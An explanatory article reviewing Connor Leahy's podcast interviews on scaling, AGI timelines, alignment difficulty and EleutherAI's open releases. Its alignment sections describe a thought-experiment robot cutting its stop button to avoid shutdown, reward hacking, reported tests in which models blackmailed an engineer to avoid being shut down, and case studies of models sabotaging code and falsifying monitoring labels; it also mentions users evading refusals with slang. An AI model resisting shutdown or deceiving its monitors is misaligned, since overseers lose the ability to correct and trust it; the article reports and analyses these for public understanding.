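# Connor Leahy's interviews on The Inside View and Machine Learning Street Talk

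## Who is Connor Leahy, and what did he say about scaling and the arrival of AGI?

Connor Leahy is an AI researcher and entrepreneur who co-founded EleutherAI in 2020 and Conjecture in 2022. EleutherAI is a volunteer collective that built large language models and released them for free. Conjecture is a company that works on alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue what its makers or humanity want. Leahy expects AI to go wrong by default, and since 2020 he has argued this at length on two podcasts, *The Inside View* and *Machine Learning Street Talk* (MLST). Michaël Trazzi (2024), who hosts *The Inside View*, recalls that Leahy was its first guest. Tim Scarfe hosts MLST, which runs technical interviews and debates.

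Around 2019, with little experience in the field, Leahy spent about two weeks rebuilding GPT-2, a language model from the American company OpenAI. He then worked as an engineer at Aleph Alpha, a German AI start-up. By his account in The Jim Rutt Show's *Connor Leahy on Deep Learning*, EleutherAI began as a joke in 2020, when he and some friends were chatting about GPT-3, GPT-2's successor, and thought it would be fun to build their own, and one of them turned out to be serious. He found that volunteers didn't want to spend an evening fixing bugs. In autumn 2021 Nat Friedman, then head of the software platform GitHub, met him for coffee in Germany and asked if he had ever thought of starting a company, which he had. He co-founded Conjecture with Gabe Alfour, who had run a crypto consultancy in France and, according to Ivy.fm's *Podcast appearances and mentions of Connor Leahy*, began to worry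 about AI after trying GPT-3.

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, here means AI that can do most intellectual work people can, though speakers on both shows use the term differently. A person's "timelines" are their estimate of how soon AGI will arrive. Scaling means making neural networks larger and training them on more data with more computing power. The scaling hypothesis is the view that scaling will keep producing more general abilities without new basic ideas.

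The main recordings are these:

- November 2020, MLST: *AI Alignment & AGI Fire Alarm* (2020), two hours with Scarfe, Alex Stenlake and Yannic Kilcher.
- 2021, The Inside View: GPT-3, EleutherAI and alignment.
- Mid-2022, The Inside View: timelines, EleutherAI and the newly founded Conjecture.
- December 2022, MLST: an interview that the show released in 2023.
- 2023, MLST: debates with the cognitive scientist Joscha Bach and the programmer George Hotz.
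- 2024, MLST: a debate with Beff Jezos, the pseudonymous figurehead of effective accelerationism (e/acc), a movement that wants technology developed as fast as possible.
- April 2024, MLST: *e/acc, AGI and the future* (2024), interviews from the day of the Jezos debate.

### How GPT-3 changed his mind

Leahy was skeptical of deep learning (DL), the training of neural networks with many layers, before he came to believe in scaling. In the chapter list of *AI Alignment & AGI Fire Alarm*, an entry on the scaling hypothesis is followed by "Connor thought DL was dead in 2017". A chapter a few minutes later covers why GPT-3 is as intelligent as a human. So within three years he had gone from dismissing the approach to comparing one of its products with a person.

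GPT-3 is a neural network, a program whose behaviour comes from billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, instead of from rules that somebody wrote. OpenAI trained it on one task, predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one) in text taken mostly from the internet. Given the words "My name is", it supplies a plausible name.

Leahy told Rutt in June 2021 that he was struck by how much GPT-3 could do without being engineered for it. It could translate, summarise and write stories, yet it was just GPT-2 with minor changes and about a hundred times the size. He said that the GPT-3 paper had astonished him and that he saw the future in it, though he granted that such judgements rest partly on hunch and a researcher's taste.

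The less hunch-like part of his case was the scaling laws. Researchers at OpenAI had trained many networks of different sizes and measured how well each predicted text. The error fell along a smooth curve, a power law, as they added parameters, data or computing power. A power law has the form

error = a × C^(−b)

where C is the resource and a and b are constants that the researchers fit to their measurements. Suppose b is 0.05. Ten times the computing power then multiplies the error by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, a cut of 11%. The next tenfold increase takes another 11% off what is left. Each step costs ten times as much as the one before and buys a little less, but the curve tells you in advance what you will get for your money. It also makes research cheaper. Leahy said that a change which helps a small model usually helps a large one too, so EleutherAI could try out a great many designs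 at small scale. Most of them made no difference or did worse than the original.

Leahy also said that, with a fixed amount of computing power, it is often better to train a very large model briefly than a small one for a long time. He illustrated this to Rutt with made-up numbers, in which a model a hundred times larger needs only ten times the data, so data grows with the square root of model size. DeepMind's Chinchilla study undercut this advice in 2022. It found that the models of the day were too large for the amount of data they were trained on, and that model size and data should grow roughly in proportion. His larger claim about scaling still held, because error continued to fall smoothly with scale.

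Rutt, who had long been associated with the Santa Fe Institute, a centre for the study of complex systems, said that people have found hundreds of supposed power laws, mostly in social science, and that many of them, when examined closely, hold in the middle of the range but fail at the ends. He asked whether this one was any different. Leahy answered that the pattern was very strong across the several orders of magnitude that researchers had studied. He limited his claim to that range, which is fair, but the pattern could still change at larger scales.

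The second gap between the scaling law and the scaling hypothesis matters more for AGI. A scaling law predicts how well a model guesses text, but not which abilities it will have at a given level of error, or whether they will ever include everything a human professional can do. The hypothesis requires the further assumption that better prediction keeps bringing new general abilities. In 2020, the best evidence for that assumption came from a single model, GPT-3.

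### Was GPT-3 already AGI?

Leahy went further on his first visit to The Inside View, in 2021. Trazzi's notes for the episode list, as one of its topics, why GPT-3 is AGI "for some specific definitions of AGI". GPT-3 could reasonably be called AGI if "general" means that a single system handles many unrelated tasks without separate training for each, but it fell far short if "general" means doing most of the intellectual work that people do. It became incoherent over long texts and could not complete a project.

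The same notes mention the obstacles to "plugging planning to GPT-N", where GPT-N is some later, larger model in the series. A program like AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go player, looks ahead through possible moves and picks one based on where it leads, whereas a text predictor produces one token at a time, and its basic procedure doesn't compare whole courses of action. So someone could accept everything Leahy said about scaling and still think that planning was an essential missing piece.

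That obstacle looks much smaller now. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026*, an episode from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, reports that current models can do software tasks that would take a human professional a full day. Tasks that long require keeping to a goal over many steps and recovering from mistakes. Developers achieved this with a lot of training beyond next-token prediction, so a strict reader of the scaling hypothesis could object that scale alone was not responsible.

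Between Leahy's two visits, other guests on the show argued about scaling. Ethan Caballero, a student at the Montreal institute Mila, appeared in an episode titled "Scale is All You Need". Blake Richards, a neuroscientist and AI researcher at McGill University, replied that scale is something you need, and that AGI is not a coherent concept. The philosopher Raphaël Millière argued against what he called scaling maximalism. When Leahy returned in mid-2022, he talked less about whether scaling would work and more about how long it would take.

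### Thirty per cent in five years

Leahy told Trazzi that Conjecture was planning for AGI within five years. He said many people in alignment considered short timelines a serious possibility, but he knew of no other organisation that had fully committed to them and acted accordingly. He thought even a 30% chance of AGI within five years was enough to justify this approach, because that timeline would require many things that a fifteen-year timeline would not, and nobody was doing them.

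This argument is about where effort matters most. As a made-up example, suppose a year of work aimed at the five-year case is worth 10 if that case comes true, because hardly anyone else is working on it. A year aimed at the slower case is worth 2 if that case comes true, because others are already working on it. If the five-year case has a 30% chance, work on it has an expected value of 0.3 × 10 = 3, compared with 0.7 × 2 = 1.4 for work on the slower case. Work on the five-year case has the higher expected value as long as the probability of that case is above about 17%.

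The conclusion depends on the 10. If five years is too short to achieve anything useful, that number is smaller and the conclusion may no longer follow. Leahy's argument was vulnerable here because he said in the same conversation that he expected the effort to fail. He still thought it was worth making, and proposed giving oneself partial credit for getting partway. But a reader who shares his pessimism and is less willing to attempt something unlikely to work could accept the same 30% and decide to prepare for AGI arriving later, when the work would have more time to succeed.

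One of Leahy's reasons for going as high as 30% was more an appeal to intuition than a calculation. He asked people to imagine being a character in a horror film, and to consider when the audience would start wondering why they weren't screaming yet. Leahy thought that GPT-3 and DALL-E, OpenAI's program for making pictures from written descriptions, were well past that point.

A reader on the forum LessWrong was unconvinced and cited SHRDLU, a program from around 1970 that held typed conversations about a simulated world of coloured blocks and moved the blocks on request. The reader argued that a cinema audience of the time would have screamed at its sample dialogue too, yet the program led to little for half a century. The reader suggested that the test shows what frightens people rather than how close AGI is.

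Somebody replied that no later system had reproduced SHRDLU's performance and that the published dialogue had probably made it look better than it was. The objector answered that, whether or not this was true, it was hindsight, since the audience in 1970 had only the dialogue to go on. There may well be good reasons to think GPT-3 was a bigger step than SHRDLU, but the horror film adds nothing to them.

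The objector has the stronger argument. The horror film comparison can help people notice something they have grown used to, but as a way of estimating a date it fails on SHRDLU, the first historical case anyone tried. The difference between GPT-3 and SHRDLU is scaling, which Leahy had explained to Rutt a year earlier. SHRDLU ran on hand-written rules for one tiny world, and its author had nothing he could simply increase to make it better at everything else. With GPT-3, researchers had measured how performance improved with scale, so the obvious next step was to train a larger model.

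### Updating all the way

The 2022 episode also set off an argument about how to change one's mind, which Trazzi labelled "update all the way bro". Its target is a habit familiar to many people who follow AI, of bringing their AGI date a little closer after each striking result. The reasoning is that if you can already tell which way the next result will push you, you should make the whole change now. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of alignment research, had a similar complaint. According to *What's BLUF?*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, he took a forecast that keeps moving in one direction as a sign of poor reasoning.

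There is a sound rule underneath. Your probability today must equal the average of the probabilities you expect to hold tomorrow, each weighted by how likely you are to end up holding it. Take someone who puts AGI by some date at 50%, and who thinks there is an even chance that next month's news will move her to 70%. Call her probability in the other case x. Then

0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × x = 50%

and x has to be 30%. If good news would lift her by 20 points, its absence must lower her by 20. Suppose she protests that no, without the news she would simply stay at 50%. Then her average for next month is 60%, and 60% is what she should be saying today. In that situation "update all the way" is correct advice.

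Alex Lawsen, an adviser at 80,000 Hours, replied on the same show in September 2022. He was not sure he had Leahy's position exactly right, but his point holds regardless. In *Alex Lawsen on forecasting AI progress*, he observes that evidence for fast progress comes in occasional big results, while the evidence against it is the many days when nothing happens, which don't make headlines. A careful forecaster adjusts slightly toward slower progress on each quiet day and a lot toward faster progress when a big result comes out, but people remember the large adjustments and forget the small ones.

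In a modified example, she is still at 50%, but each week has only a 5% chance of a result that would raise her forecast by 20 points. For her expected change to be zero, her forecast must fall by about 1.05 points in each quiet week, so nineteen quiet weeks offset one breakthrough. If she skips those small reductions, her forecast rises with every announcement and never falls.

So a run of moves in one direction doesn't prove a mistake. *What's BLUF?* gives the example of a huge asteroid hitting the Earth between the years 2000 and 3000. The probability should fall slightly each day that no asteroid arrives, perhaps for the whole thousand years. Each step is predictable and correct, because a small chance of an enormous jump upward balances them. In AI, the suspicious pattern is a string of *large* jumps in the same direction, with nothing in between.

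Something like that string had just occurred on Metaculus, a website that pools its users' forecasts. The expected date of AGI had moved earlier twice in 2022, after results such as Chinchilla and PaLM, a large language model from Google. Lawsen said a friend had checked whether excited newcomers were responsible, and found that the median had also moved earlier among people who had forecast on the question before.

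Lawsen's sharpest point is that the more progress you expect, the more a week without any should count against your view. Someone who has updated all the way should therefore lower their confidence a lot whenever things go quiet. That is correct, and it applies to anyone with a five-year horizon, but to tell whether Leahy's number was too high, we have to look at how many quiet weeks there were.

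Lawsen was closer to Leahy on the broader question than the dispute suggests. He argued that extending the ordinary curves smoothly leads to very strange outcomes quite soon. This was his answer to sceptics, who often say that we should expect things to carry on as normal and that AGI is not normal. He only denied that economic growth curves alone could justify a confident forecast.

### The five years so far

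Leahy's five years end in mid-2027, and part of that time has at least felt quiet. According to the 80,000 Hours episode, its host, Rob Wiblin, recorded a video on why many experts had longer timelines than a year earlier, but the mood reversed before he published it. The programmer Andrej Karpathy dismissed AI agents as "slop" in October 2025 and two months later called them alien tools that were shaking up his profession. Shifts in both directions fit Lawsen's rule, which is to lower expectations when little seems to happen and raise them when a lot does, though the episode says the mood tended to lag behind events.

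Since that reversal, signs of faster progress have accumulated. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026* reports that models are getting better at long software tasks faster than the measurements can keep up. It also cites the revenue of Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, which was growing at an annualised 8,400%. If that growth continued, Anthropic's revenue would reach the size of the whole world economy in 2028. This is the very strange place Lawsen described, and his caution applies here too, because no company can outgrow the economy it sells to. The trend is a good reason to watch the next few years closely, but it can't reliably predict a date.

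The day-long software tasks are the better evidence for Leahy, because people are paid to do that kind of work. But they cover only software, and his timeline was for AGI. They do support his narrower claim that the five-year case deserved somebody's full attention in 2022.

Leahy gave 30% as a probability that justified acting, so the absence of AGI in mid-2027 would not refute him. It would favour a sceptic who had said 5%, but only by 95 to 70, while the arrival of AGI by then would favour Leahy by six to one. The two would first have to agree on what counts as AGI, and Leahy was already saying in 2021 that by some definitions it had arrived.

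## Why did he expect alignment to be hard, and what did his critics answer?

Short timelines are alarming only if alignment takes longer than the time available. From his first MLST appearance in November 2020, Leahy argued that it would, and the show notes sum up his view of alignment as "philosophy with a deadline". According to the notes to *AI Alignment & AGI Fire Alarm*, he compared AGI to climate change, but with harder problems, a shorter deadline and worse consequences. Alignment involves philosophy because someone has to decide what a machine should aim at before anyone can build that aim into it, and people have disagreed about what is worth aiming at for thousands of years.

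The episode's chapter list gives the order of the discussion. The ideas in it are standard in alignment research and build on each other.

### Muddled wishes and capable machines

One early chapter has the title "Humans dont have a coherent utility function". A utility function gives every outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the person prefers. Suppose a woman prefers a week in Rome to a week in Paris, Paris to London, and London to Rome. No set of numbers fits, because Rome would have to score higher than itself. A travel agent could charge her one euro for each swap to a trip she prefers, and after three swaps she would have her original ticket and three euros less. Real people's wishes contain plenty of such loops, so a machine can't simply copy them. It has to resolve the contradictions, and people may not like how it does so.

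Greater intelligence doesn't obviously make an AI easier to align. The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any goal can go with almost any level of intelligence. A chess program doesn't start to care whether its opponent is enjoying the game as it gets stronger. Instrumental convergence is the claim that the same intermediate steps help achieve very different goals. Money, computing power and staying switched on are useful whether the aim is curing cancer or making paperclips. Eliezer Yudkowsky, in his essay *AGI Ruin*, treats both ideas as basics that his readers should already accept.

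Leahy explained the danger with a coffee robot in the Open Source Initiative's *Episode 3*. The robot's only goal is to fetch coffee as fast as possible, so it goes through the wall and runs over the cat. When its owner tries to switch it off, it fights back because it can't fetch coffee while it is off. It doesn't need consciousness or a will to live to do this.

### The stop button, with numbers

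Say the robot expects 10 units of reward if it delivers the coffee and 0 if somebody stops it, and it puts the chance of being stopped at 40%. Leaving the button alone is then worth

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

If cutting the button's wire takes 1 unit of effort, cutting it is worth 10 − 1 = 9, so the robot cuts it.

The obvious fix is to reward the robot for being stopped. If it expects 10 units from delivering the coffee, a reward of 10 makes it indifferent to the button, so it won't spend effort on the wire. With a reward of 12, it would rather be stopped, and the quickest way to get stopped may be to do something frightening. The reward therefore has to match exactly what the robot expects from carrying on, and that amount changes. When it learns halfway to the kitchen that there is no milk, it expects only 7 units from finishing, so the reward of 10 now leads it to try to get the button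 pressed.

Even a reward that kept matching the robot's estimates would only make the robot indifferent to whether the button was pressed. It would have no reason to fix a broken button or tell its owner about it. Researchers want corrigibility, a disposition to help people correct the machine, which is much harder to specify as a reward.

The weak point in this argument is the step from "could" to "will". If orthogonality is true, a brilliant machine can have a terrible goal, but we still don't know how often training would produce one. *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* criticises the same step in Yudkowsky's similar argument, drawing on shard theory, a research programme about how human values form. It argues that they form through a fairly simple process, on principles much like those of today's deep learning, so developers may be able to guide a similar process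 in a machine. George Hotz, who thought truly aligned AI was impossible anyway, told Leahy in 2023 that people seek power mainly because of the evolutionary pressures that produced them, which AI won't share. But the coffee robot needs no instinct to resist being switched off, since it can't fetch the coffee once it's off. The shard theory objection is stronger because it concerns which goals the machine ends up with.

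### Two places for training to fail

The stop-button example also assumes that the engineers can choose the robot's goal, but with a neural network they can only choose a training signal and hope that the network learns the right goal.

Outer alignment is the question of whether the training signal rewards what the makers want. A cleaning robot that earns points when its camera sees no dirt could learn to cover the camera. Inner alignment is the question of whether the trained system then pursues what the signal rewarded. A program trained to leave mazes where the exit is always a green door may learn to look for green doors. It would then walk past an exit painted red, and its perfect training score would not have revealed the problem.

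The 2020 episode has a chapter on this titled "humans are misaligned AI". Evolution selected people for leaving descendants, but people invented contraception. The comparison shows that a selection process can produce agents whose goals differ from what it selected for. However, developers inspect their results and correct course, which evolution never did.

### What ChatGPT added

Leahy returned to MLST in December 2022, within weeks of ChatGPT's release, for an interview published the following April as *AVOIDING AGI APOCALYPSE* (2023). OpenAI had trained ChatGPT with reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. In RLHF, people compare the model's answers, a second network learns to predict their ratings, and further training pushes the model towards answers that network scores highly. This training made ChatGPT far more pleasant to use, but users got around its refusals by asking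 in cutesy internet slang.

The notes from Machine Learning Street Talk list RLHF among the topics, and they describe Leahy's main plea as a call to better understand AI systems as they grow more powerful and spread through society. RLHF doesn't supply that understanding, because trainers can use it to change a network's answers without knowing why it gave the old ones or why it now gives the new ones.

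The notes also list "the mystery of mode collapse", in which a language model keeps returning to a few continuations instead of varying among many. Asked repeatedly for a random number, it favours the same one. Early ChatGPT wrote nearly all its poems in one rhyming style, and it was hard to get it to use another. An article in the episode's reference list, written at Conjecture, attributed the effect in an earlier OpenAI model to RLHF, but its author then learned that OpenAI hadn't used RLHF on that model. The mistake makes it harder to use mode collapse as evidence against RLHF in particular. But it fits Leahy's broader complaint, because people who studied the model closely could not tell from its behaviour how it had been trained.

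His other argument in the interview was about what the notes call "futuristic whack-a-mole". A futurist describes a way AGI could cause a catastrophe, somebody proposes a fix, and the futurist describes another. Fixing every scenario they come up with doesn't make anyone safe, because there may be many more that neither has thought of, especially when the system is smarter than both of them.

A critic could reply that the same argument would rule out building bridges, since nobody can list every way a bridge might fail, and people still build them. But a highly capable system working against its makers, unlike a bridge, could search for the weaknesses they missed. The argument is strong when applied to such a system, but it adds little to the case that one is coming.

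### A hundred years or five

On The Inside View in 2022, Leahy told Trazzi that people would certainly solve alignment if they had a hundred years. He doubted that they could do it in five, since almost nobody was working on the problem and there was no safe way to run the decisive test. If a test of a dangerous enough system went wrong, it would be too late to learn from it.

Leahy started to describe this as a disagreement with Yudkowsky, then corrected himself. Yudkowsky also thinks the problem has a solution but doesn't think anyone will find it in time, and Leahy said he mostly agreed. Leahy was more hopeful, however. He thought a simple idea that clears up the confusion might be close at hand, and compared today's researchers with people before modern science, who were baffled even by things that now look simple. He called this possible, though not likely, and his bet on interpretability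 depends on that possibility.

Leahy had not calculated the hundred-year figure, and in a debate with Hotz a year later he guessed that Hotz and a group of other smart people could solve the technical problem in about ten years. One would expect such a wide range for a problem that nobody knows how to begin, but the difference matters a great deal to anyone deciding how long a delay to ask for.

### Joscha Bach

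Joscha Bach, Leahy's most philosophical opponent, talked with him for ninety minutes on MLST in June 2023. Some listeners thought Leahy was standoffish and dismissed interesting subjects, while another remarked that the two agreed on quite a lot.

In the quotations and summary that accompany Machine Learning Street Talk's *Joscha Bach and Connor Leahy* (2023), both men said that much of human intelligence lies outside the individual brain, in culture, tools and other people. Bach compared civilisation to a child that takes no responsibility for its own survival. Leahy said that ruin is the default for any intelligent species that can't coordinate. Both would be glad to live alongside a friendly AGI.

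Leahy and Bach disagreed about whether people can control the course of AI. Bach considered global control unrealistic, and held that "human values" can't be formally specified because individuals determine their own. Leahy answered that people have more control than the default outcome suggests, and that it might be enough to find some values that most people endorse. These are disagreements about facts, though the facts are hard to establish. We can observe whether international agreements hold, and a survey could begin to test how much people's values overlap.

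When Bach described a world in which everyone has a helpful AGI, Leahy agreed that it would be good, but said that somebody has to work out how to build it, and "if you don't do that, you die, Joscha". Trazzi read this out to Bach later that year in The Inside View's *Joscha Bach on how to stop worrying and love AI*. Bach replied that he expected to die within thirty years or so anyway, and that AGI offered at least a chance of avoiding an otherwise certain death. He agreed that good AGI won't appear by itself. He thought there was a lack of research on AI that can share purposes with people, and suggested starting with something about as clever as a cat, under safety rules like those in biotechnology.

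The point about dying anyway is weaker than it sounds. Leahy was worried about everybody dying at once, including Bach's children, and Bach himself said in the same conversation that the purpose of life's pleasures is to carry agency into the future through new generations. By that standard, an old man's death and the end of humanity are very different losses. They are more alike only if intelligent machines also count as descendants, and Bach leans toward that view. He spoke of "mind children", said that he cared about all his children, and thought it would be wrong to lock the world into humanity's present primitive state. No experiment could settle this disagreement with Leahy, who had told him in the debate that he cared about his friends and family having a great time, not about the unfolding of thermodynamically efficient processes.

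Bach asked Trazzi whether anything had ever got better because people delayed it. Trazzi suggested the Cuban missile crisis, and Bach replied that nobody had postponed a war, since nobody had wanted one. He also argued that safety committees count the harm a technology might do but forget the harm of going without it. He said there would probably be no internet if such a committee had vetted it in advance.

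That drawback is real, but Bach's question doesn't address why Leahy wants time. If alignment needs decades of research, a delay helps, but only if people use it to do that research. Bach conceded the most important premise here when he told Trazzi that AIs would not make the right decisions by default. He compared current systems to golems that follow whatever script their makers put under their tongues and may be hard to stop if the script is wrong. He still thought AGI was unlikely to deliberately wipe out humanity. Earlier, he had declined to estimate the odds that half of humanity would die within fifty years from causes other than AI, so it is hard to say how far apart he and Leahy were on overall risk.

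### Aligning with the longest game

Bach proposed instead aligning AI with whatever agent plays the longest game. He was willing to call that agent God, after Thomas Aquinas's idea of the best possible agent. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, he gave the example of cancer, which plays a shorter game than the organism it lives in.

The reasoning comes from the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. In a single round, defecting always scores higher. Suppose instead that the game continues after each round with probability d, and that each player stops cooperating for good once the other has defected. Steady cooperation then earns an expected 3/(1 − d) points. Defecting earns 5 now and 1 in every later round, for an expected total of 5 + d/(1 − d).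 Cooperation does at least as well when d is 0.5 or more, and its advantage grows the longer the game is likely to last.

But this works only because the other player can retaliate. If one side is too strong for the other to punish, it collects 5 in every round by taking what it likes, however long the game lasts. Leahy's reply in the debate drew on this weakness. He said several superintelligent systems might well cooperate, because they would be coherent enough to do so, but they could cooperate against humanity. In The Great Simplification's *TGS 184 Connor Leahy Transcript* (2025), he made the same point by asking Nate Hagens who would win if a more intelligent species wanted our resources. Bach himself had given an example when he compared humanity's effect on most other species to that of an asteroid.

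Bach also argued that a wise enough agent would change what it wants. He said Leahy treats his preferences as fixed, and that one can't justify theft by saying "I like chocolate". Parents, for example, learn to want what their children need, including trips to the dentist. Trazzi tested this by asking whether Bach would accept a deal in which somebody kills his dog, wipes the family's memory of it and leaves ten dollars in his pocket. Bach said no. Simply caring about the dog rules out that trade, but it is hard to see how the longest game does. Bach may still be right that some preferences are better than others, but if a machine's preferences can change on reflection, Leahy's side needs to know what they will become.

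### What alignment training does now

The stop-button problem was a thought experiment until 2025, when Anthropic tested leading models in fictional dilemmas and found that some would blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down, though nobody had written a reward for doing so. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, written in May 2026, reports that Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in up to 96% of runs, but that no Claude model from Haiku 4.5 onward had done so.

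How Anthropic got there bears on the whack-a-mole argument. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared several kinds of training on older Claude models. Training on scenarios much like the test improved the test score but did not help on separate audits of the models' behaviour, as Leahy would have predicted. Other training carried over much further. Teaching a model to advise users facing their own ethical dilemmas, a situation quite unlike the test, reduced its misbehaviour on the test to almost nothing. According to Clauday's *Anthropic Says Teaching Why Beats Teaching What*, 3 million tokens of this advice worked as well as 85 million tokens of scenarios imitating the test. In another comparison, training on good responses cut blackmail from 22% to 15%, and adding the ethical reasoning behind the same responses cut it to 3%.

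This is the best evidence against Leahy's pessimism to emerge since he set it out. It also gives some support to Bach's complaint to Trazzi that training a machine by punishment, like punishing a child, teaches it only what it will get punished for.

A model with no record of blackmail can still misbehave in many other ways. In 2026 Anthropic also published case studies in which leading models from several developers sabotaged code, assisted fraud and falsified the labels used to monitor other AI systems. The false labels are the most worrying in light of Leahy's argument, because developers need accurate labels to detect the other misbehavior.

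## Was it right to build and release open language models?

Leahy warned that AI would go wrong by default while helping to build language models that anyone could download. Some people in alignment thought this brought the danger closer. In 2019, though, when he first had a model to release, he decided not to release it.

### The GPT-2 copy

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2 but held back the full 1.5-billion-parameter version because it feared people would use it for spam, fake news and fake accounts. Leahy, then a student, trained a model of the same size on computers that Google lent to researchers for free. This took him about 200 hours and cost €600 to €800. On 6 June he published an essay, *GPT2, Counting Consciousness and the Curious Hacker*, in which he said he would release the model on 1 July and asked readers to convince him not to.

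A week later Leahy announced that he would not release it. He had talked for an hour with three people from OpenAI and came away with more respect for their reasons, but still inclined to release it. Buck Shlegeris, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, changed Leahy's mind by arguing that somebody would one day build a truly dangerous model, and that by then researchers would need to be used to waiting when a colleague raised a safety concern. Leahy still stood by most of what he had written about GPT-2 itself.

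The philosopher Nick Bostrom's name for the problem here is the unilateralist's curse. Suppose ten groups could each release a harmful model, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging it harmless. If every group acts on its own judgement, the chance that at least one of them releases it is

1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 65%

so the group that is most wrong decides for everyone. By announcing his plan and asking for objections, Leahy gave other people a chance to catch his mistake. Several readers on LessWrong admired this, though one thought he should have written to OpenAI privately before issuing what amounted to a public ultimatum.

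Leahy gave up less than he had thought by withholding his copy of GPT-2, because it was much weaker than OpenAI's model. His *Addendum* (2019) compares the two on perplexity, which is roughly the number of words a model is choosing between when it predicts the next one, so lower is better. On one of the three tests, OpenAI's model scored 8.63 and his scored 109.47. He doubted that his copy was even as dangerous as the smallest GPT-2, which was already public. He still withheld it, partly because someone might save computing power by using it as a starting point, and partly because releasing it would have undercut his argument. He called the decision mostly symbolic. It is good evidence that he listened to critics, but it shows less about what he would do with a model people really wanted.

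In August 2019 OpenAI noted that nobody had yet published a model as large as the full GPT-2, although several organisations could train one. By November, when OpenAI released the full model, others had published larger ones. Willison (2024), in *GPT-2 five years later*, puts the cost of training something comparable from scratch at about $20. Jack Clark, one of the OpenAI staff who had talked to Leahy, compared the episode to financial trading, where someone can be right about what will happen and still get the timing wrong.

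### What EleutherAI released

EleutherAI's first big release was the Pile, about 800 gigabytes of text for training language models. Volunteers filtered text from a huge collection of web pages and added medical papers, scientific preprints, Wikipedia and other sources, so a larger share of it was technical writing than in most such datasets. An anonymous enthusiast known as the Archivist hosted it.

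Three families of models followed. The largest GPT-Neo had 2.7 billion parameters, GPT-J had 6 billion and GPT-NeoX had 20 billion. Google again supplied computing power for the first two, and the cloud company CoreWeave let the group train the third in return for help testing its hardware.

Leahy told the Open Source Initiative that the models EleutherAI released were much smaller and much less capable than GPT-3. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, about 65 times as many as the largest GPT-Neo, 29 times as many as GPT-J and nearly 9 times as many as GPT-NeoX. The ambition to match GPT-3 appears in the notes to The Gradient's *Connor Leahy on EleutherAI, Replicating GPT-2/GPT-3, AI Risk and Alignment* (2022), which describe the GPT-Neo family as designed to do so, and in a heading in Trazzi's highlights from his 2022 interview, which refers to "GPT-3 size" models.

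### His defence

Leahy told Trazzi that 99% of the damage from GPT-3 was done the moment OpenAI published the paper. He compared GPT-3 to the atomic bomb, whose only secret was said to be that it was possible. He thought everyone at OpenAI, Google Brain and DeepMind understood what GPT-3 meant, and only the alignment community was slow to notice. He told people who worried about Russian disinformation that if a few hackers could build such models, the Russian government could too.

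That is a good answer about governments, but it barely addresses people who can't train a model but can download one. It also fits badly with his other remark to the Open Source Initiative that, around 2020, only a few dozen people really knew how to build large models. He said they all worked at big companies, and that the work was like alchemy, full of secret tricks. If so, the paper revealed the idea but not the practical knowledge needed to carry it out, which EleutherAI helped to spread.

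The 99% argument alone also doesn't explain why Leahy held back his model in 2019 but didn't hold back EleutherAI's models later. OpenAI had already published a paper on GPT-2, so by the same argument most of the damage should have been done, yet he withheld his model to support a norm of caution. When EleutherAI began releasing models, OpenAI was keeping GPT-3 behind a paid service, partly on safety grounds. One could argue that the norm had lapsed by then because models larger than GPT-2 were public.

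He also argued that safety researchers need real models to study. Training a large model is very expensive, but experimenting on a finished one is cheap, so EleutherAI could pay for training once and many academics could benefit. Sceptics had told him to use GPT-2 and to name three experiments that needed a larger model. He said he could have named three, but that this missed the point, because he had learned most of what he knew by building the models and studying them closely.

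Leahy could point to some research that used the models. David Bau's laboratory used GPT-J in research on editing a model's memory, which included changing a language model so that its output placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Redwood Research, an alignment group, used GPT-Neo models. But Leahy didn't name a finding that researchers could not have made with GPT-2, and he would have needed one to answer the sceptics fully.

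He also claimed that EleutherAI had made alignment respectable among machine learning researchers. Five core members changed jobs as a direct result of the project, and four of them went into alignment. That is a high proportion, but the group is very small, and the count leaves out everyone who learned how to train large models from EleutherAI's chat server and then used the skill elsewhere. Much of the benefit also came from the community, which might have formed around private research, although a public goal attracted many of the volunteers.

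Leahy said he did not want everything to be open. He said EleutherAI decided case by case and would not have released a model with a quadrillion parameters, since nobody could know what it would do. He thought some related open-source groups, which did want to release everything, were making a mistake. As an analogy, he said he was glad nobody had banned electricity over the risk of shocks, but that nuclear weapons, which also use electricity, belong in a different class.

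The best evidence for this policy is that EleutherAI, according to Leahy, found at least two ways of making models more capable before anyone else and at first kept both secret. One was chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. He didn't say what the other was. Keeping such an idea secret arguably matters more than withholding a medium-sized model, because anyone with access to a good model can use the idea immediately and for free.

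He was less sure about GPT-J. "It may have been a mistake to release GPT-J," he told Trazzi, though on balance he thought it wasn't. He had seen researchers use it, and what he had learned at EleutherAI helped him set up Conjecture, where secrecy became the default. He said people who disagreed were not being unreasonable.

### Status and going it alone

In a comment on the interview, one LessWrong reader gave a less flattering account of Leahy's motives. In this account, an ambitious man with a talent for machine learning decides to publish large models to raise his status, then looks for a reason why publishing them is good for the world, and finds one. Later, to raise his status again, he founds a company backed by investors. The reader didn't claim to know that this was true, only that everything Leahy had done was compatible with it.

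Status-seeking could explain most careers, which makes it a weak explanation of Leahy's. If he had stayed silent, he could have been protecting his reputation among alignment researchers, and some people did attribute his decision to withhold the GPT-2 copy to status. Another reader called this guessing at motives "Kremlinology of the heart" and said it punishes people for trying to do good. The critic retracted the comment, saying that even if it was true, it was neither kind nor necessary.

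Other critics made a better case that didn't depend on guessing his motives. They argued that outsiders should look especially closely at anyone who takes a risky step more or less alone, stands to gain from it and answers to few people. Trazzi replied that Leahy had talked to others in the field before founding Conjecture. He added that nobody had expected EleutherAI, which began as a joke on a chat server, to attract thousands of people, and asked whether the founders should have deleted the server once it did. One critic thought this question showed well how people drift into large risks, because at each stage stopping means disappointing those who have already done the work.

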